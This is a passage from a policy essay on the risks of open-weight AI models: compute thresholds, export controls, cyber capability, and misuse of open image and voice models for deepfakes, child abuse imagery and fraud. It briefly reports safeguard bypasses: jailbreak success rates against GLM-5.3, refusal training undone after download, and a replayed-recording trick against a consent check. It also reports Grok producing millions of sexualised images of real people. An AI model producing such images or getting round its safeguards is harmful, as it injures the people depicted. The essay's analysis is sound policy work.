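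The expected catastrophe has not happened so far. In early October, Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold and that, more than a month after its release, there was little public evidence that much had changed. Later that month, developers disclosed a rush of critical vulnerabilities. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it, and concedes that "fine" understates how expensive and turbulent the period ahead will be.

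Lambert also points out that a criminal with a working browser attack still has to get people to visit a malicious site. A rise in disclosures is ambiguous evidence, since defenders looking for flaws produce disclosures too. The head start may have prevented serious harm, or the danger may have been smaller than many people feared. The absence of a disaster doesn't show which, because there is no comparable case in which a model like Mythos came out with open weights on the first day.

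### Do compute thresholds catch the models that matter?

Laws that use a compute threshold assume that the most dangerous models are among those trained with the most compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model's provider must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

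California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A company that has trained such a model must publish a report whenever it releases one and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If its yearly revenue is also above $500 million, it must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The table compares these thresholds with rough estimates of the compute used to train several open models.

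| Model | Estimated operations | Above 10^23 (EU, general-purpose) | Above 10^25 (EU, systemic risk) | Above 10^26 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokoro v1.0 | 3 × 10^20 | No | No | No |
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 5 × 10^22 | No | No | No |
| Z-Image | 3 × 10^23 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| Kimi K3 | 10^25 or more | Yes | Borderline | Probably not |

DeepSeek-R1 was only about four months behind the frontier in January 2025, yet it was below the EU's upper compute threshold. Kimi K3 is close to that threshold. If Moonshot used no more text than for K2, pretraining took 9.7 × 10^24 operations, and whether K3 exceeds the threshold probably depends on how much compute post-training used. Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as for K2, to reach California's threshold in pretraining alone.

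California's threshold also excludes some closed models at the frontier. Kaplan reported, for example, that Claude models advanced the frontier in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. A company's plan for catastrophic risks may still affect how it handles its smaller models, but the law does not require a report on each one.

Better algorithms make any fixed threshold less useful over time. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer can match a 10^26-operation model with 10^25 operations about 15 months later. The threshold may catch the first model with a dangerous ability but miss later ones that need less compute, which is the problem Toner describes with fixed-capability targets. EU law partly accounts for this by letting the Commission change the threshold or designate a model below it as a systemic risk, for instance because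 of its capabilities or number of users. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions by January 2027 and every year after.

The EU's AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from writing the technical documentation it requires for other general-purpose models, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models classed as posing systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines also exclude models whose licences forbid commercial use or make some users buy a separate licence, so FLUX.2 [dev] and Kimi K3 probably do not qualify, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. The exemption mostly helps providers of smaller models under licences such as Apache 2.0.

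SB 53 took effect in January 2026. EU rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Models already on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Does a weaker open model add little risk?

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on advanced AI exports that relied on open models lagging behind closed ones. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but anyone could still publish open weights. The department said that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, and that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks for now. Closed models weaker than the best open model would not have needed a licence either. In May 2025, just before companies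 had to comply, the department announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a more careful, six-step test of marginal risk, meaning the harm that open models add beyond what closed models and existing tools such as search engines already allow. An analyst identifies a specific threat, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the defences that already deal with it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, considers how easily new defences could deal with the extra risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to earlier studies of misuse, they found the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk in many cases, including cybersecurity.

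An open model six months behind the frontier could still be the most useful one an attacker can get. CAISI and AISI tested American models with their outer safety systems off, but a criminal has to use the public versions, which may refuse a request or alert the developer. Nobody can ban a user from a downloaded model, and AISI notes that people with the weights can often easily undo its training to refuse harmful requests.

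Anthropic's tests support this concern. When Fasano and colleagues simulated misuse, simple tricks defeated the safeguards of GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of attempts, while the same tricks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM's developer, and other techniques may work better against Claude. But CAISI also found that the earlier GLM-5.2 never refused to continue in ten attack-building tests.

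Price matters too. AISI estimates that a full attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro was less capable, but an attacker could make more than 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.6.

None of this settles the marginal risk, because defenders can use the same models, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. But it does mean that the lag alone is the wrong measure. The lag figures do not compare an open model with what an attacker could get from a closed model with its safeguards on, which is the comparison that matters.

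### Do export controls preserve a lead?

American export controls restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips. The AI Action Plan calls for stricter enforcement, on the reasoning that adversaries with less compute will have weaker AI. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. A gap of this size is consistent with effective controls, but the figures do not show how large it would have been without them.

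The controls have leaks. According to The Decoder, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged in July that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips despite the controls. Lambert and Brand described smuggling and the use of data centres abroad. They also think the developer LongCat very probably trained one model entirely on Chinese chips.

It is also hard to judge whether the controls work without an agreed goal. Toner told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that there has been "very little clarity and very little agreement" about what they are for. Toner considers them useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many organisations can build the huge clusters needed to train frontier models. The controls might therefore slow the development of the next Kimi model, but they do little to stop a criminal from using it once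 its weights are public.

The United States has no lead to preserve in open models. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was about three months ahead of Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, by Raschka's measure. Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American strategy of leading through frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. If foreign businesses choose models mainly on price and control, a seven-month lead for closed American models may not bring the influence that the Action Plan is meant to bring.

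### Restrict, delay or adapt?

People who want to restrict or delay open releases emphasise that a release is permanent. AISI warns that once the weights are public, the developer can never again monitor use or repair weak safeguards. Henry Papadatos, director of the safety organisation SaferAI, argues that developers should not open-source dangerous capabilities because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

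Supporters of open models reply that hospitals and software companies need strong tools too, ideally ones they can run privately. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. The network company Cisco has released open models called Antares that look for vulnerabilities in code. AISI itself uses open-weight models for safety research that would be impossible through a closed service. It says the benefits of these models include being able to host them privately and not being subject to a provider's changes.

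Some developers have tried a middle course, such as Z.ai's two-week delay. In the 12-month example above, though, two more weeks would cut the share of unprotected systems only from 67% to 63%. Moonshot said it had removed hacking data before releasing the weights of K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), but AISI found the model comparable to Mythos 5. It might have been stronger with the data, but attacking a network also takes ordinary coding and planning skills, which a developer cannot remove without spoiling the product.

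Governments have done less about open models than about closed ones. The White House has a new voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain frontier models, but The Next Web reports that it does not yet cover open ones. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) argues that open models need their own approach, because rules designed for closed services assume the provider stays in control. It still treats open innovation as crucial.

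Members of Congress have also proposed keeping Chinese models out of the United States. The No Adversarial AI Act, a June 2025 bill, aimed to stop federal agencies from using AI from China and three other countries. Such a ban could protect government data, but anyone who wants to attack an American company would still have access to the weights. It could also leave defenders with weaker open models than their attackers have.

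Restricting American releases would not help much either. Even without Ergo, K3.1 Pro would still be the most capable open model. If every developer outside the United States also stopped publishing, closed models' lead would start to grow. Any delay long enough to protect a hospital would therefore need the cooperation of Moonshot, Z.ai and the Chinese government.

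## What happened where open models were already good enough to misuse?

People misused open image models on a large scale while those models still trailed closed ones. By the end of 2024, a single website offered more than 34,000 downloadable models for imitating real people, most of them women. There is evidence that criminals have used synthetic voices for fraud, but nobody can tell which models they used. Closed services have also done great harm. Around New Year 2026, the chatbot Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

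### Why a trailing model can still do harm

The gap between open and closed models measures their relative quality, but a model can be used for a particular crime once its own output is good enough for the crime to work. An open model that has reached that point does not become less dangerous when closed models improve.

FLUX.1 [dev] was 49 points behind the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis scale when Black Forest Labs published its weights in August 2024. By September 2026 it was 354 points behind, and voters would have chosen the closed leader 88% of the time. But the weights had not changed, so anyone who had them could still make the same pictures.

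Voices and images are a good test of this idea because a fake doesn't have to be very good to do harm. A cloned voice only has to convince a frightened relative for a few minutes over the phone. A fake sexual picture can humiliate someone even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. In cybersecurity, open models reached a dangerous level only in 2026, so there is much less history to learn from.

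### Models made to imitate real people

The best evidence on images comes from *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study of the public descriptions of models on two hosting sites, Civitai and Hugging Face. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons.

By December 2024, Civitai hosted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", and people had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. About 80% were LoRAs, small add-ons that adapt an image model to a subject. Some of the models imitated people who were hardly famous, including one person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

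The researchers then took 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and FLUX from the two sites, leaving out rarely downloaded ones, and labelled each by hand.

| Base model | Versions examined | Made to imitate a real person | Downloads of those versions on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 10,991 | 810 (7%) | 759,049 |
| FLUX | 4,358 | 1,271 (29%) | 721,705 |

About 96% of the models that imitated a real person imitated a woman. FLUX had been out for about five months, yet its deepfake versions had almost as many downloads as those of Stable Diffusion, which was more than two years old. Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, the month FLUX was released. Stable Diffusion was evidently good enough for this misuse, but a better open model still seems to have increased it. More people may misuse a tool as it gets better or easier to use, so a single threshold for "good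 enough to misuse" is a simplification.

Hawkins and colleagues think the main cause was that fine-tuning takes little data and computing power. Some uploaders said they had needed only 20 photographs, and according to one tutorial, fine-tuning could be done in 15 minutes on consumer hardware. Hobbyists moving to a popular new model could explain part of the jump, but not all of it, because the share of FLUX LoRAs on Civitai that imitated real people also rose, reaching 44% in December 2024.

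These figures measure the supply of and demand for tools, not the number of victims, since one download may lead to thousands of pictures or none. Many of the pictures may be harmless, as only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% were tagged "nude". However, Civitai's rules gave uploaders a good reason to hide a sexual purpose, and the study could not include models that people exchanged privately.

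### Images of child sexual abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and has them removed. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of such abuse in 2025. These included 3,443 videos, up from 13 in 2024.

Other counts grew much more slowly. The total number of images and videos rose by 14%, according to *Infinite violations AI fuels surge in extreme child abuse imagery report finds* (Desmarais, 2026). Combined with the rise in videos, this implies that still images fell from about 7,000 to 4,600. Reports containing realistic AI material rose from 193 to 491, according to *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (The Independent, 2026). The IWF warns that its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public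 reports, so they are a poor guide to how much material exists. The rise in videos is so large, though, that a change in searching is unlikely to explain all of it.

The increase in videos came soon after the tools improved. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that many more open video models became available in 2025. Closed video models also improved in that period, so the timing alone does not show whether offenders used open or closed ones.

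In *Harm without limits*, the IWF calls open models the "tool of choice" for making child sexual abuse images, even though it estimates they are several months behind commercial services. They run on the offender's own computer, where no company can refuse a request or keep a record. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 models adapted to make abuse images, including some that imitated known victims. Some forums ban members who use online services such as Grok, because the activity could be traced.

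These offenders value secrecy more than having the best model, so they would probably keep using open models even if closed ones pulled further ahead. Others are less careful about secrecy. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the IWF also found people had used Grok's app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

### Fraud with cloned voices

The FBI first reported crime involving AI separately in its figures for 2025. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) gives 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, about 4% of all losses reported to the bureau's internet crime centre. Investment fraud accounted for most of this, at $632 million. Distress scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, cost victims just over $5 million.

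Businesses lost at least another $30 million to AI-assisted scams that used emails impersonating colleagues or suppliers. Criminals sometimes follow up with a call in a senior manager's cloned voice, but the total also includes cases where AI only wrote the text.

These figures include only cases in which victims reported that AI was involved. Victims who believed a fake voice was real might never mention AI, which would make the total too low. People fooled by a human impersonator could also blame AI by mistake, which would inflate it. SecureWorld regards the $893 million as a minimum, and undercounting does seem likely to be the larger error, since the most convincing fakes are the hardest to notice.

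The complaints are even weaker evidence about open models. Someone who hears a cloned voice on the phone cannot tell which program produced it, and few victims have a recording that an expert could examine. The losses therefore show that voice fraud happens, but not that open speech models caused any particular part of it.

### How well did closed services prevent misuse?

In early 2025 a fraudster could clone a voice without using an open model. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six companies had not taken basic steps to prevent cloning without the speaker's permission. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked users to tick a box saying the speaker had agreed, according to NBC Miami.

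Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers got past this by playing an old recording from a computer. Descript had the best protection, asking for a recording of a particular consent statement, which is hard to fake without another cloning service. But Descript, like Speechify, Lovo and PlayHT, required only a name and email address to open an account, as Claburn reported.

ElevenLabs and PlayHT also produced more convincing clones than any open model in the 2025 deception test. A criminal who wanted the most believable voice would have done better with a closed service, and its safeguards would have done little to stop them. The companies may have tightened those safeguards since then.

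In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the social network's built-in chatbot, to undress people in photographs using its closed image generator, and it posted the results publicly. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

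They used two AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked some of the results by hand. They cautiously estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images and classed 65% as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total.

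The second estimate is higher partly because it includes men and children and covers 11 days. It also counts people in underwear or swimwear, so not all the images were explicit. But even the lower estimate far exceeds what earlier specialist websites had published. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

The owner of a closed model can stop a kind of misuse quickly, but only if it chooses to do so everywhere the model is available. On 8 January, X limited image generation to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week it blocked requests to Grok's account on X for images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues reported that Grok's separate app and website still let people make sexual images in private.

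### What share of the harm comes from open models?

Nobody has measured what share of misuse involves open models, and it probably differs by type of misuse. Open models seem to dominate among organised producers of child abuse images, judging by what the IWF sees on their forums. Casual users are more likely to choose whatever is easiest, which in January 2026 was Grok. There isn't enough evidence to estimate the share for voice fraud, even roughly.

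Many cases are hard to classify. A website that offers to undress people in photographs looks like a closed service to its customers, but its owner may be running a modified open model. A count based on what victims and investigators can see would then understate the role of open models.

Image files sometimes record which model and add-ons produced them. Researchers could use this to estimate the share of abuse images made with open models, but the IWF says the information is easy to remove, so the sample would consist mainly of images from careless offenders. Even an accurate share would not measure how much risk open models add, because some offenders would switch to a closed service if they had no open model.

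### Which safeguards survive a download?

Most of the safeguards that companies advertise are part of the service around a model, so anyone who runs the weights themselves can decide whether to keep those safeguards.

| Safeguard | Who has to act | Effect on someone who already has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Consent check for cloning | The company running the service | None |
| Filter on requests and results | The company running the service | The user can switch it off |
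| Watermark or label | The developer or service | The user can often remove it |
| Filtering of training data | The developer, before release | Lasts until someone trains the model further |
| Removal of adapted models | The hosting site | None on existing copies |
| Removal of harmful images | Websites and social networks | Limits sharing, whichever model made the image |
| Ban on possessing an abusive tool | Police and courts | Applies to the user directly |

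Filtering the training data affects the model's weights, so the effect remains after someone downloads the model. A model trained without sexual images will be worse at making them. However, removing known abuse images is not enough, because a model can combine things it learned separately, and fine-tuning can restore what the developer left out. Fine-tuning can teach a model a real person's face in the same way it teaches a company's house style.

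Watermarks have a similar weakness. If a separate program adds the mark after the model has made a recording or picture, the user can leave that program out. A mark built into the weights through training is harder to remove, though further training may weaken it. In either case, the absence of a mark doesn't prove that a recording or picture is real.

Hosting sites can make adapted models harder to find. At the end of 2024, Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people on its pages but did not clearly prohibit models that could produce them. Hawkins and colleagues found 1,884 deepfake models in their hand-labelled sample from Civitai, compared with 197 on Hugging Face, whose rules required the consent of the people shown. The comparison is rough because the researchers selected the two samples differently and Hugging Face is less specialised in images.

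Enforcement seems to matter more than wording. Civitai also banned realistic depictions of children and blocked uploads that broke its abuse-material rules, and the researchers found no models for making realistic images of children there. A few people also account for much of the supply. One user had uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" models, so closing a small number of accounts could noticeably reduce it. But the worst material can move to places with no such rules, such as the dark-web forum with the 202 models.

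### Laws on images, labels and tools

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, an American law, deals with images after someone has made them. Since 19 May 2025, it has made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required websites and apps that carry users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) gives the penalty for companies as $53,088 per violation.

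The law's main advantage is that it applies equally to images from Grok and images from a model on a home computer. But it relies on victims finding the images. The FTC (2026), which enforces the removal rule, says that platforms must also remove known identical copies. Someone with a model can still make a new image, which the victim would have to report too. The FTC warned at least 15 companies just before the deadline, according to McNees. These warnings show that the agency means to enforce the law, but they don't show that fewer images are circulating.

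The European Union requires companies that provide generators of synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The marks may help websites label ordinary synthetic content, but criminals who run their own models have good reason to remove the marks.

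A second European rule also took effect on 2 December, after an outcry over Grok (*European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*, 2026). It bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images, videos or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that make child abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

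Providers must have adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection, before they put a system on the European market (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The developer of an open image model probably can't detect abuse on somebody else's computer. Developers may find it difficult to publish strong image models in Europe if regulators insist on safeguards that users can't disable after downloading a model. If regulators accept safeguards that users can switch off, the ban will mainly affect closed services and the owners of undressing apps.

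There is little sign yet that the EU's ban on AI nudification has had an effect. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, one day after the ban took effect, that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU. That is too soon to judge the law, but the sites' owners had known the date for months.

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received royal assent on 29 April, is the law that best fits downloadable models. It bans making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool designed for creating child sexual abuse images, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. Under section 72, a tool can be a program, a service or electronic information, so a small LoRA file would count. A general image model would not, unless someone had adapted it for this purpose. A hosting company is not liable if it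 did not know about the file and removes it promptly once it finds out.

This offence can be used against someone working alone and offline if the police find the file. It did not take effect at royal assent, and the official text still listed it as not in force in August 2026. The Act also lets the government authorise organisations to possess such tools for testing, according to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. Developers could then find out before release whether their models can produce abuse images, which nobody can safely test without legal permission.

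### Speech models that developers held back

In March 2024, OpenAI described Voice Engine, a model that could clone a voice from a 15-second recording. The company gave it to a small group of partners and held back a wider release because of the risk of misuse. But XTTS v2, an open voice-cloning model, had been available since November 2023, and companies such as ElevenLabs were already selling voice cloning. In May 2024, OPB's *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* reported that popular services still let testers imitate political leaders.

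OpenAI's decision not to release Voice Engine widely kept one more tool away from criminals, possibly a better one than they had, but they could still clone voices with other tools. No one can tell whether the decision prevented any fraud, because Voice Engine was never widely available for comparison.

Microsoft tried to withdraw an open speech model after releasing it. The model, published on 25 August 2025, could produce up to 90 minutes of conversation between four speakers (*VibeVoice*, 2025). On 5 September, Microsoft announced that it had found people using the model in ways it had not intended and had removed the code. It gave no details of the misuse.

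Volunteers had already made a backup the day before the announcement, according to GitHub's *VibeVoice* (2025), the page for their copy. The larger version of the model, with 7 billion parameters, was still available in August 2026 from other people's pages, including Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*. Microsoft's page still linked to the weights of a smaller version. The withdrawal may have discouraged some casual users, but anyone who wanted the model could still get it.

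X and Microsoft both acted within about two weeks of the first signs of trouble. X's restrictions sharply reduced the number of images because every request to Grok on X went through X's computers, but Microsoft had no such control over the copies of its model.

In December 2025, Microsoft released a smaller VibeVoice model with a set of ready-made voices and no means of adding others. Microsoft said this was partly to reduce the risk of deepfakes, and asked people who wanted a different voice to contact the company. This restriction is harder to get around than a filter because users would have to build the missing part themselves, but they could also download a copy of the older model.
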